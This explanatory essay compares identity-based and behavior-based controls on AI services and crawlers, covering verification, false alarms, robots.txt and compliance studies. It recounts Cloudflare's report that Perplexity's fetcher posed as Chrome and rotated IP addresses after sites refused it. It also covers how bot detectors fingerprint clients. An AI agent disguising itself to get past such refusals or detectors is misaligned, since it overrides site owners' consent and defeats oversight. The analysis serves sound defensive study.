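# Declared identity versus observed behavior as a basis for AI safety controls

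## Declared identity, verified identity and observed behavior

AI companies decide who may use their models and for what, and websites decide which AI systems may read their pages. Some of the safety controls that enforce these decisions rely on identity, meaning who or what is making the request. Others rely on behavior, meaning what the request contains and what else the same party has been doing. Computer security used both long before chatbots existed, checking identity with passwords and guest lists and behavior with spam filters and intrusion alarms. Much of what its practitioners learned also applies to AI.

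A request for a chatbot to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code could come from the code's maintainer, who wants to patch them, or from a criminal who wants to exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses nearly the same example. It announced a trusted access program, meaning one that gives vetted users capabilities or looser safeguards that others do not get. The wording of the request does not show which of them is asking. A provider can look at the sender, checking whether the account belongs to a company that maintains the software. Or it can look at the conduct around the request, such as whether the same account went on to ask for working attack code, or whether thirty accounts opened on the same afternoon are each submitting a different piece of one program.

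### What a control can go by

Identity controls differ widely in how much evidence they require for a claimed identity. A declared identity is what a person, program or model claims to be, without proof. The standard example is the user agent, the line of text in which a web client names itself to a site, where anyone can enter any name. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that even an honest operator may have trouble with the user agent. An AI agent that runs inside the Chromium browser may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, but its operator may also want sites to know it is an agent.

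A verified identity is a declared identity backed by evidence, such as a document check, a cryptographic signature or vetting. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, propose signatures for automated web traffic. A crawler's operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. For each request, the crawler's software computes a signature over the site's address, a creation time and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor can copy the crawler's name but cannot produce the signature without the private key. For people, a passport check similarly ties an account to a legal person. Passport checks are often part of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which providers use to establish who a customer is before or while serving them.

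Lists of internet addresses fall between declared and verified identity. A crawler's operator can publish the addresses it uses, and a stranger cannot easily send traffic from them. But Meunier and Major note that the operator often rents those addresses from a cloud company that also publishes them as its own, so an address is only weakly tied to the business currently using it.

Observed behavior is what an account, program or model does, including its traffic, the content of its requests and its links to others. A content classifier uses observed behavior to sort requests or outputs automatically into allowed and suspect. It can assess the request about vulnerabilities without information about who sent it. A cross-account traffic detector also uses observed behavior, although it may give little weight to any single request. It looks for accounts that act together, for example by using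 the same payment card or sending questions built on the same template at the same hours. It is suited to finding accounts like the roughly 24,000 fraudulent ones reported in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The detector uses identity data only to link one account to another, so the name on a shared card doesn't have to be genuine.

### How identity and behavior fail

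A declared identity fails as soon as someone lies. Verified identity is harder to defeat, and NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*, part of the US standards institute's guidance on checking identities, lists the usual methods. An applicant can forge a driver's license or assemble papers for a person who does not exist. A thief can use a stolen license and feed the camera a deepfake video of its owner. A con artist posing as an employer can persuade a job seeker to hand over documents. Signing keys can also be stolen, and the thief's requests will carry a valid signature until the operator notices and replaces the key.

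Some customers pass the identity check honestly and then let others use their accounts. A consultant might lend a colleague a login, or a proxy service might pass on requests under its own accounts or addresses, hiding the real users. The passport is genuine and the face matches it, so a stricter document check would not help. Only the account's later behavior could reveal that someone else is using it. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, traces this use of behavior to a report that James P. Anderson wrote some nineteen years earlier about the "masquerader", an intruder working under a legitimate user's name. Anderson proposed searching the logs for use at odd hours, or for unusual frequency and volume.

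Behavior also has weaknesses. It can be ambiguous, as with the request about vulnerabilities, whose purpose even a perfect reading of the text would not reveal. A careful attacker can also disguise their behavior or spread it across so many accounts that none looks unusual. Anthropic, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed other traffic in with its distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

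### Rare harm and false alarms

Every control produces false positives, where it treats a legitimate user or request as harmful, and false negatives, where it lets a harmful one through. An identity check produces a false positive when it rejects a researcher who has no accepted passport, and a false negative when it admits a vetted customer with bad intentions. Missing credentials are weak evidence of malice. Meunier and Major write that if a site cannot fetch the key behind a signature, the identity stays unverified, which does not prove that the sender is malicious.

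False positives are usually the harder problem for detectors of behavior because the base rate, the share of all users or requests that is harmful, is low. A hypothetical service has 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful. If its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones, it will flag 95 harmful sessions and about 100,000 legitimate ones each day.

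| | Harmful | Legitimate | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99,999 | 100,094 |
| Let through | 5 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,906 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful. Here it is 95 ÷ 100,094, or about 0.1%. For each harmful session it catches, the detector flags more than a thousand innocent ones. In general,

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

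and when harm is rare the last term swamps the rest. A detector that caught all 100 harmful sessions instead of 95 would still have a precision of 0.1%. One that wrongly flagged 1 legitimate session in 100,000, instead of 1 in 100, would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and nearly half of its alarms would be real.

Axelsson reached much the same threshold for intrusion detectors, programs that search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore such alarms, and doubted that any detector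 could reach the required rate while still catching half or more of the intrusions. A detection pattern made general enough to catch new variants of an attack also catches more innocent activity. Axelsson acknowledged that the probabilities were assumptions, and a log record is much smaller than a conversation, but the argument depends only on harm being rare.

Some current classifiers do far better than 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports a system that refuses 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, the imaginary service would issue 5,000 refusals a day. At most 100 of them could be correct, so precision could not exceed 2%. Whether 2% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged user. A refusal in one session out of 2,000 is an annoyance, which a provider can reduce by sending the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing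 it. A permanent ban or a report to the police on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

A provider can also screen in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a first classifier that uses little compute and screens every exchange, and a more accurate one that uses more compute and checks only the exchanges the first has flagged. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the worked example, about 1 in 1,050 flagged sessions is harmful, roughly 95 times the original base rate. Suppose a second detector had the same 95% detection rate and 1% false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first one's. It would leave about 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, a precision of roughly 8%. Two classifiers that read the same text are unlikely to be that independent.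 For example, both are likely to flag a professional security tester's request because it resembles an attack. A different kind of evidence, such as a verified employer, could help more than a third classifier reading the same text.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every alarm.

A provider can likewise count flags per account before acting. An ordinary user with 50 sessions, each with a 1% chance of a wrong flag, would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of collecting five or more flags if the errors were independent. An account that used all 50 sessions for attacks would collect nearly 50. The security tester is again the exception and would trigger the detector every day. But counting works only if the sessions belong to one account. If an attacker opens 50 accounts and uses each once,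 the provider sees 50 seemingly unrelated accounts with one flag each.

### The price of another identity

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the problem of one party using many identities. It considers networks in which strangers' computers store files for one another, with several copies of each file kept on different machines. If three of those machines are really one machine under three names, the copies on them protect the file no better than a single copy would.

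Douceur asked how a computer could verify that two remote identities belong to separate parties. It could require each identity to solve a puzzle that takes substantial computing power, but a party with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant could then pass as ten participants. If the tests take place one after another, there is no limit, because the attacker can reuse the same computer for each puzzle. If accepted members can vouch for newcomers, an attacker who controls enough accepted identities to meet the vouching requirement can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which categorized 90 papers, found no general solution.

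An AI company is a central authority over its own accounts, so this result does not apply to it directly. But a company that asks new users for a phone number in practice hands that role to the phone carriers, and its accounts become about as hard to multiply as phone numbers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, passing a text-message check for an online platform cost on average $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia over the year to July 2025. The researchers attribute the high Japanese price to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. One SIM card can be reused for hundreds of platforms, like the freed-up computer in Douceur's argument. List prices also don't reflect how often verification fails. The researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with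 one large vendor and over 90% with another.

An identity control is therefore only as strong as the cost of getting another identity after a ban. As a rough formula,

attacker's cost = cost per identity × (volume wanted ÷ volume obtained before a ban)

The campaigns that Anthropic reported involved 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account. If each account had cost only the American text-message price, the identities would have cost about $6,200, or about $118,000 at the Japanese price. Either sum would be small for a company that trains AI models, though the actual cost may have been quite different, and the formula leaves out what the attacker pays to use the model.

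The provider can raise the cost of each identity or shorten its life by spotting bad behavior sooner. Halving the amount of abuse per account before a ban raises the attacker's costs as much as doubling the price of an account. The provider can also use links between accounts. If one ban exposes a payment card used by 500 accounts, the attacker loses all 500 at once. Honest customers pay for an identity only once, which is the best argument for making it expensive, but some cannot get one at all because they lack the right papers.

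The formula is of little use for harms that don't require many requests. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer needs only one identity that lasts for one conversation, so their total cost is the cost of that identity. Banning that identity afterwards is too late, so the control has to stop the first request.

### Lists of the bad and lists of the good

A control based on identity or behavior also needs a default for anything unfamiliar. An allowlist admits only the parties it names, while a blocklist admits everyone except those it names. Marcus Ranum's essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) attacked the blocklist approach as "enumerating badness". Ranum, who had designed firewalls, observed that a typical antivirus package recognized about 75,000 viruses, while his own computer had about 30 legitimate programs on it. He argued that it made more sense to list the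 30 and let nothing else run. The list of viruses would never be complete, because by the estimates he cited, 200 to 700 new threats appeared every month.

Ranum applied the same reasoning to behavior. He helped set up a system for an online bank. It compared incoming requests with a complete list of correctly formed web addresses and diverted any others to a locked-down server. Executives told him their own networks were too complicated for such lists. He answered that a technology chief who did not know what the company was running could not plan its capacity or its security.

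That answer works better for a bank than for a service open to the public. Schneier argued in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting* (2011) that allowlists suit places that admit few people, such as an office, and blocklists suit places that admit almost everyone, such as a casino. General-purpose computers had mostly used blocklists because people run such varied software on them, but Schneier expected allowlists to become more common, as they had on the iPhone.

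Lists of approved items also go out of date. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) describes the upkeep for a list of approved programs. The most exact way to identify a program is by its cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. Every security patch changes the hash, so an administrator must add the new value promptly, or the patched program will be blocked, and delete the old one, or the vulnerable version can still run. Approving a publisher's signature instead avoids most of this work, but it also admits the publisher's old, flawed versions. Approving by file name is the weakest method because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a harmless one. The guide advises organizations to assign dedicated staff to maintain the list.

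Whether a control on an AI service can list what it allows depends on what is being listed. Nobody can write down every legitimate question that people might put to a general-purpose chatbot, so a control on the content of requests has to recognize the bad ones, and it will raise some false alarms. Customers, crawlers and models are few enough to name. Even so, many websites take the approach Ranum objected to and list the AI crawlers they want to keep out. They do this in robots.txt, a public file that sets out which pages named crawlers may fetch, and the list misses any crawler with a new name.

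## Robots.txt and crawlers listed by name

Site owners who don't want AI companies to copy their pages usually start with robots.txt. According to Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, the Dutch software developer Martijn Koster proposed the file in 1994, when crawlers were beginning to index the web and some site operators wanted to tell them which pages to leave alone. Its rules are now an internet standard, RFC 9309. The file relies entirely on declared identity, because each crawler looks up its own name and follows the rules listed under it.

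### How the file works

The file sits at the root of a site, at an address like example.com/robots.txt, where anyone can read it. A short one that names an AI crawler might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. Before it fetches anything else, it should download this file and look for its name. Its name is in the first group of rules, where the slash after "Disallow" covers every page, so it should fetch nothing more. A crawler that doesn't find its name should follow the group marked with an asterisk. In this example, it may fetch everything outside the drafts folder, even if it is an AI crawler launched last week.

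A robots.txt file doesn't stop GPTBot from taking the pages anyway. The web server sends the file and then answers later requests as usual, unless the owner has set up a separate block. Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for a large share of the web, compares the file to a code of conduct posted at a community pool. Well-behaved visitors comply, and the others risk a ban only if somebody is watching.

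An owner could instead turn the file into an allowlist by using the asterisk group to close the site to all crawlers and then naming the ones that may come in. An honest crawler with a new name would then stay out, but so would archives, small search engines and academic projects the owner has never heard of. Few owners accept that tradeoff. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study led from UC San Diego, examined about 40,000 consistently popular sites and found that fewer than 2% had a rule closing the site to all crawlers.

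The standard also lets a crawler treat a site as unrestricted if its request for robots.txt returns an error such as "forbidden". An owner who refuses every request from unknown bots, including requests for robots.txt, has therefore set no rules for them. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), a census of the 10,000 most popular sites, at first wrongly counted 715 sites that refused its request as closed to every AI crawler, and reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot. The corrected figure was 16.8%.

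### The names a site has to know

A website owner who objects to AI training has to find out what each company calls its training crawler. Many companies also run other programs, each with its own name, that index pages for AI search or fetch a page when a user asks a question.

| Company | Training | Search | Fetching for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
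| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Google | Google-Extended | Googlebot | Google-Agent |
| Perplexity | | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent, FacebookBot | | Meta-ExternalFetcher |

Googlebot collects pages for Google's search index, and Google can also use those pages to train AI models. Blocking Googlebot would make a site far less visible in Google's search results, so Google lets owners opt out of training alone by listing Google-Extended in robots.txt, even though it isn't a crawler. Apple offers Applebot-Extended for the same purpose. Both companies still copy the pages, and owners have to trust them to keep the pages out of training.

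The names also go out of date. Many robots.txt files still list "anthropic-ai", which Anthropic has replaced with ClaudeBot and no live crawler currently uses. Company documentation can also be wrong. Meta documented Meta-ExternalFetcher as the name its AI assistant uses to fetch pages, but Liu and colleagues never saw that name in their logs. The assistant arrived as FacebookExternalHit or Meta-ExternalAgent, so a site owner who copied the documented name into robots.txt would not have blocked it.

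A list of the main AI crawlers has about two dozen names. Liu and colleagues tracked 24, including three opt-out names like Google-Extended. In May 2026, Thunderbit, a software vendor, estimated that a comprehensive block list would have about 25. *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (Petrosyan, 2026), a list maintained for website marketers, gives each crawler's name, official addresses and crawl rate, and Petrosyan expects it to grow. One person could easily type out two dozen names, but every site has to keep its own copy of the list current.

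Site owners quickly began listing GPTBot, the first famous AI crawler name, in robots.txt. OpenAI announced the crawler in August 2023, and Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found about 125,000 sites naming it by the end of that month and 578,000 by November. Growth has since slowed, and most sites still name no AI crawler. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers 11,100 landing pages. About 76% had a robots.txt file, but only 31% named any specific bot, and 12.7% named an AI crawler to keep it out. Newspapers named bots far more often, with 66% listing five or more. Thunderbit found AI-specific rules on 17% of the top 10,000 sites.

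Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reports that another 27% of sites block AI crawlers through a rule against all bots. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of under 2% from Liu and colleagues, even allowing for the two years between the two reports. Zyte may be counting rules that block bots from only part of a site.

The number of sites that block a crawler varies with the crawler's purpose. In AnswerIndex's corrected census, 16.8% of sites with a readable file blocked GPTBot and 17.8% blocked CCBot, whose operator, Common Crawl, supplies many AI companies with training data. Only 6.7% blocked OAI-SearchBot. Some owners surely want to appear in ChatGPT's search results without contributing to training, and separate names let them ask for that. Others may have copied a list written before OAI-SearchBot existed, and the files alone don't show which owners did so.

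Listing crawlers by name also lets a publisher open its site to a paying customer by deleting that customer's entry and leaving the others in place. Liu and colleagues found that 484 sites removed their rules against GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many of these sites belonged to publishers that had sold OpenAI a license, including Condé Nast and Stack Exchange.

### Artists who cannot edit the file

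Creators can use robots.txt only if they can edit the file. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would probably use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. When the researchers described a tool that would actually block crawlers, over 97% of all the artists wanted it. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks, and most participants lived in North America, so the sample may lean toward people already worried about AI. If so, the low awareness would be more striking, because worried artists should know the most about their options.

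Of the 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew of robots.txt, 27 had never used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file. The researchers then found that more than three quarters of 1,182 artists' websites used one of eight hosting services. Only one service, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a single switch that added ten AI crawlers to the file, but only 49 of its 293 artists had turned it on.

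Squarespace promised that sites using the switch "won't be scanned to train AI models", but it couldn't guarantee this because compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Its customers also couldn't see which crawlers the switch covered. Carbonmade, another hosting service, listed only GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers. A hosting company can solve the problem of scale by maintaining one list for thousands of sites, but if it omits a crawler, the omission affects every site.

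### Which crawlers obeyed

To test whether crawlers follow robots.txt, Liu and colleagues set up two small websites. The file barred all crawlers from one site and barred AI crawlers by name from the other. From September 2024 to March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven of them, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, respected the file. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, read the file and fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it, which puzzled the researchers because they had not asked ChatGPT to visit.

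In November 2024 the team also sent AI assistants to the sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products checked robots.txt and fetched nothing else. Many apps in ChatGPT's store fetch web pages through crawlers run by outside companies, and the researchers found 23 such crawlers by testing apps from a list of the top 5,000. Only one properly read and obeyed the file. Twenty never requested it, one usually skipped it, and one requested it incorrectly because of a bug.

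Another research team published a less favorable result in 2025. The team analyzed 40 days of logs from 36 websites at its own institution, which recorded visits from 130 bots that declared a name and many that did not. It served successively stricter versions of robots.txt, which first asked bots to slow down, then to keep to one part of a site, and finally to stay away. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. It also varied by type of bot, and AI search crawlers were among those that rarely checked the file.

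The falling compliance makes sense if bots follow the file when they lose little by doing so. A crawler can wait between requests and still get every page eventually, but it gets nothing if it obeys a full ban. If that is the reason, a bot's good behavior under a mild rule is weak evidence that it would obey a ban, which is the rule most opponents of AI training want.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly measured different bots. Liu and colleagues based their favorable result on seven crawlers, nearly all run by large companies that document their crawlers' names and promise to respect robots.txt. The logs of the 36 sites covered 130 bots of many kinds, including many from operators with less reputation to lose. Both teams found that many bots that fetch pages for AI products never checked the file, though Liu and colleagues found this in outside companies'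 crawlers and not in the big companies' own.

The experiments also differed in design. Liu and colleagues kept their rules fixed on two new sites with basic text and images, where a crawler lost little by leaving. The other team changed the rules on working websites. Some crawlers store a copy of robots.txt and reuse it, so they can break a new rule before they have seen it. That could explain some violations after each change, but not those by a bot that never requests the file.

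### Borrowed names

Compliance with robots.txt is hard to measure because anyone can send requests under the name GPTBot. Scrapers have a good reason to use a well-known crawler's name, since many sites block unfamiliar bots but allow Googlebot so that they appear in search results. If a scraper calling itself Googlebot ignores robots.txt, the site's logs will record the violation under Google's name.

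The most direct check is to compare the sender's IP address with the list that the crawler's operator publishes. Liu and colleagues counted 21 real crawlers among their 24 names, but operators published addresses for only nine of those. Anthropic, for example, did not publish any for ClaudeBot at the time. For crawlers without a list, the researchers searched the web for other people's reports of the same name arriving from the same small block of addresses.

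The team with the 36 websites looked for spoofing in its own logs. If nearly all the requests under one name came from a single network operator, the team treated requests under that name from other networks as possible impostors. This method needs no help from the crawler's owner, but it would miss an impostor who rents servers from the cloud company that hosts the real crawler, and it would wrongly flag a real crawler whose owner had moved some servers to another network. It also fails if the impostors' requests outnumber the real crawler's, since the impostors' network then looks like the normal one.

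Spoofing makes well-known crawlers look less compliant than they are. Scrapers that declare no name make overall compliance look higher than it is, because nobody can match them to an entry in robots.txt and compliance rates for named crawlers leave them out. TollBit's *State of the Bots* for the last quarter of 2024 estimated that the average site received almost as much scraping from unidentified programs as from identified AI bots.

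### Fetching a page because a user asked

The rules are least settled for programs like ChatGPT-User, which load a page because somebody asked a chatbot about it. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits because a user initiates them. Perplexity says Perplexity-User generally ignores the file for the same reason. Anthropic says all three of its bots, including Claude-User, obey robots.txt.

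ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested it in November 2024. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that OpenAI removed its commitment to obey the file from its documentation on December 9, 2025. Google took a similar position in March 2026, when it added Google-Agent to a list of user-triggered fetchers that generally ignore robots.txt.

The case for exempting page fetches that users request is that they resemble ordinary web browsing. Nobody expects Chrome to check robots.txt before opening a page, and a person who asks a chatbot to read the same page has made much the same request. If a site disallows Claude-User and Claude obeys, a person who asks Claude to read one of the site's pages gets an error, even though they could open the page themselves. The standard doesn't settle the matter because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it doesn't make clear what counts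 as a robot.

Publishers can answer that a browser shows the reader the whole page, with its advertisements and subscription offers, while a chatbot may pass on only a summary. Few readers then click through to the publisher's site. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* cites TollBit's estimate that European publishers got one human visit from AI apps for every 179 visits by AI bots. A single question can also trigger many more page loads than a person would make by hand. Liu and colleagues note that fetched text could still end up in training data if the company trains on its chat logs.

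Both arguments have merit, but the browser comparison is stronger when a user names a particular page than when the user asks a general question and the software decides which sites to visit. The name ChatGPT-User covers both cases, so a site owner can't use robots.txt to permit one and refuse the other.

The disagreement also affects the most widely quoted compliance figures, which come from TollBit. The company sells websites tools to control AI bots and charge them for access, so it benefits when robots.txt looks inadequate. It counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator says about its obligations. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* put bypasses at 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. Digiday reported that TollBit's figure had reached 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT-User by the last quarter of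 2025. Most of that quarter had passed before OpenAI withdrew its commitment.

TollBit's *State of the Bots* for the first half of 2026 covers 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. According to Search Engine Journal, about 15% of the identified AI page fetchers on European sites reached pages that the sites had disallowed. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 30%, which was a share of all AI scraping. ChatGPT-User fetched disallowed pages from almost half of the European sites whose robots.txt named it, and the shares for Bytespider and YouBot were similar.

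TollBit also found that bots ignored robots.txt instructions nearly three times as often on the typical European site as on the typical North American one. Digiday asked two other companies that monitor bots whether European sites were affected more. Cloudflare's data did not show more bot requests in Europe, though bots made up a larger share of traffic there. DataDome saw no consistent gap between the regions. Neither comparison directly tests TollBit's robots.txt finding, but both suggest that TollBit's results depend partly on which publishers are its customers.

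A low bypass count can also be misleading. As PPC Land points out, a bot can't break a rule that nobody has written, so a fetcher that few sites disallow will record few violations however it behaves. Only 9% of European sites disallowed Claude-User, for example, against 26% in North America. It is fairer to compare the share of disallowing sites where each bot broke the rules, as TollBit did for ChatGPT-User, than to compare total violations.

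OpenAI says it honors rules against OAI-SearchBot, so a site that disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User drops out of ChatGPT's search answers but may still have its pages fetched for users. PPC Land cites a study from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, including visits by humans.

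### Turning crawlers away by name

A site owner who doesn't want to rely on a crawler's cooperation can set the server to refuse requests from particular names. Liu and colleagues measured how common this was by visiting the top 10,000 sites first as an ordinary Chrome browser and then under two of Anthropic's crawler names. About 15% of the sites blocked their software under every name, so the test couldn't show whether those sites also block the Anthropic names specifically. Another 14% served the browser but refused requests under the Anthropic names. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also listed the two names in robots.txt, so counts based on robots.txt alone miss many sites that block AI crawlers.

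The test also showed how a crawler can get around these blocks. The sites refused the researchers only because they had given the name of an Anthropic crawler, and they could get the page by switching back to Chrome's name. Blocking by name does stop a crawler like Bytespider if it keeps declaring itself, which robots.txt failed to do in the same study, but it also gives the operator a reason to stop using the name.

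Many owners let Cloudflare maintain the list by using its switch for blocking AI bots. Liu and colleagues tested the switch on their own site with their 24 AI crawler names and another 590 names from a public list. It blocked 17 AI crawlers. Cloudflare had not published its list, so owners who used the switch could not tell which crawlers still got through. Among the popular Cloudflare sites whose setting the researchers could determine, 5.7% had the switch on.

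Cloudflare has since reorganized its controls around what bots do. In July 2026, according to PPC Land, it introduced separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents acting for a user. Since September 15, it has blocked training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements on newly added sites. ChatGPT-User counts as an agent, so Cloudflare blocks it on those pages by default, however OpenAI interprets robots.txt. A crawler that does several jobs is subject to the strictest rule that applies to any of those jobs. A site owner who blocks training will therefore also block Googlebot, and may lose search traffic.

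Cultural institutions have had more trouble with bots that don't identify themselves. The Engelberg Center, a law and policy center at New York University, surveyed libraries, museums and archives whose online collections had been overloaded by crawlers. The institutions reported that some bots identified themselves clearly, while others tried to hide where they came from. The center concluded that robots.txt does not currently prevent such overload effectively. A crawler that claims to be Chrome and spreads its requests over many addresses doesn't match any entry in robots.txt or any block by name. In 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using such a crawler.

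## Perplexity's undeclared crawler and signed bot identities

Perplexity runs an AI search service that reads web pages and answers questions from them. Some Cloudflare customers had disallowed Perplexity's two declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, in robots.txt and had also set firewall rules to block them. These customers complained that Perplexity could still access their pages. Cloudflare's engineers found that the firewall was blocking both crawlers on those pages, so something else was fetching the content.

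*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues, August 2025) describes the test that Cloudflare then ran. Its engineers bought several new domains, which no search engine had indexed and nothing public pointed to, and put pages on them. Each domain's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers from the whole site, and firewall rules blocked both of Perplexity's declared crawlers. When the engineers asked Perplexity about the domains, it still answered with details from the pages.

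Because the domains were new, Perplexity could not have taken the details from an old copy or from another site that quoted them. The firewall blocked both declared names, so a visitor using another name must have fetched the pages. Cloudflare identified that visitor as a crawler with the user agent of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. It used IP addresses outside the ranges Perplexity publishes, and it switched addresses, and sometimes networks, when a site blocked it.

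Cloudflare saw the same pattern on tens of thousands of other domains. It counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from Perplexity's declared crawler and 3 to 6 million from the undeclared one. If those figures are right, the undeclared crawler made between a tenth and a quarter of Perplexity's requests. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared crawler, Perplexity drew on other websites instead, and its answers lacked details found only on the original pages.

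Corral and colleagues ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, found that the site disallowed it, and stopped. The engineers then removed the rule from robots.txt and served a block page instead. ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no other crawler came in its place. Four months later, OpenAI dropped its promise that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt, so the first half of the test might go differently now. The second half is the closer comparison with Perplexity because it shows what a crawler does after a site refuses it.

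Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the undeclared crawler's characteristics to a blocking rule available to all customers, including those on free plans.

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity replied the same day that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, Perplexity claimed that the 3 to 6 million daily requests came from BrowserBase, a service that rents out cloud browsers, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through it. On those numbers, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5% of the traffic. *Debating The Open Internet* (Harrison, 2025) notes that Perplexity had first said the bot wasn't its own.

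Perplexity could be right about the volume of requests without explaining the results of Cloudflare's test on new domains. The test linked particular page fetches to particular questions that Cloudflare's engineers asked Perplexity, and a few dozen requests would have been enough to produce the answers. The daily total, by contrast, depends on Cloudflare recognizing the same crawler on other people's sites. If many companies rent browsers from one service, their traffic may look similar, and Cloudflare did not publish enough about its method for outsiders to check whether it could tell the companies apart.

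Harrison, a partner at the investment firm Contrary, describes an earlier case in which a website owner blocked Perplexity in robots.txt in June 2024 and found that it could still summarize an article on the site. The server logs showed visits from an automated browser that did not send Perplexity's user agent. Harrison concludes that Perplexity was probably doing what Cloudflare accused it of.

Perplexity also argued that the behavior was legitimate. Fast Company Middle East observed that the company did not deny that its agents bypass robots.txt. Perplexity again said that these agents fetch pages because users ask for them. One user quoted by Harrison went further and thought it proper for such software to send a browser's user agent.

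The test partly fits Perplexity's description, because all the fetches on the new domains followed a question. They therefore don't show that Perplexity used the undeclared crawler to build an index or train a model. But the argument about user requests only explains why a fetcher might ignore robots.txt, which Perplexity-User could do under its own name. The Chrome user agent made a difference only after a site had refused the declared name, and by then the site's wishes were clear. Daring Fireball (2025) compared Perplexity's reply with the ChatGPT result, which showed that a popular assistant could fetch pages for its users and still respect a site's refusal.

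Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the finding. It sells bot detection, and a month earlier it had announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. Reports of crawlers ignoring robots.txt make those products look more necessary, and Perplexity accused Cloudflare of wanting "a clever publicity moment". This interest is a good reason for caution about the traffic totals, which only Cloudflare could measure. It matters less for the test, which anyone with a new domain, a firewall and a Perplexity account could have repeated. Cloudflare expected the crawler's behavior to change as soon as the post appeared, so a repeat today might not give the same result.

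### Recognizing a bot that gives no name

The customers' firewall rules failed because they relied on a declared identity. Cloudflare found the crawler through its observed behavior, using what Corral and colleagues call a combination of machine learning and network signals, though they don't say which signals.

Some evidence comes from the connection. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and each version of Chrome sends a characteristic list. A simple scraping script can copy Chrome's user agent in one line of code, but its list of encryption methods will be different unless the programmer has taken the trouble to copy that too. The detector can also check whether the request comes from a home broadband address or from a data center, which few people browse from.

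A page can also include code that reports the browser's screen size, installed fonts, time zone and graphics hardware. Together these form a fingerprint, which the detector checks for contradictions. For example, if a browser is identified as running on a Mac but reports the graphics software of a Linux server, the identification is probably false.

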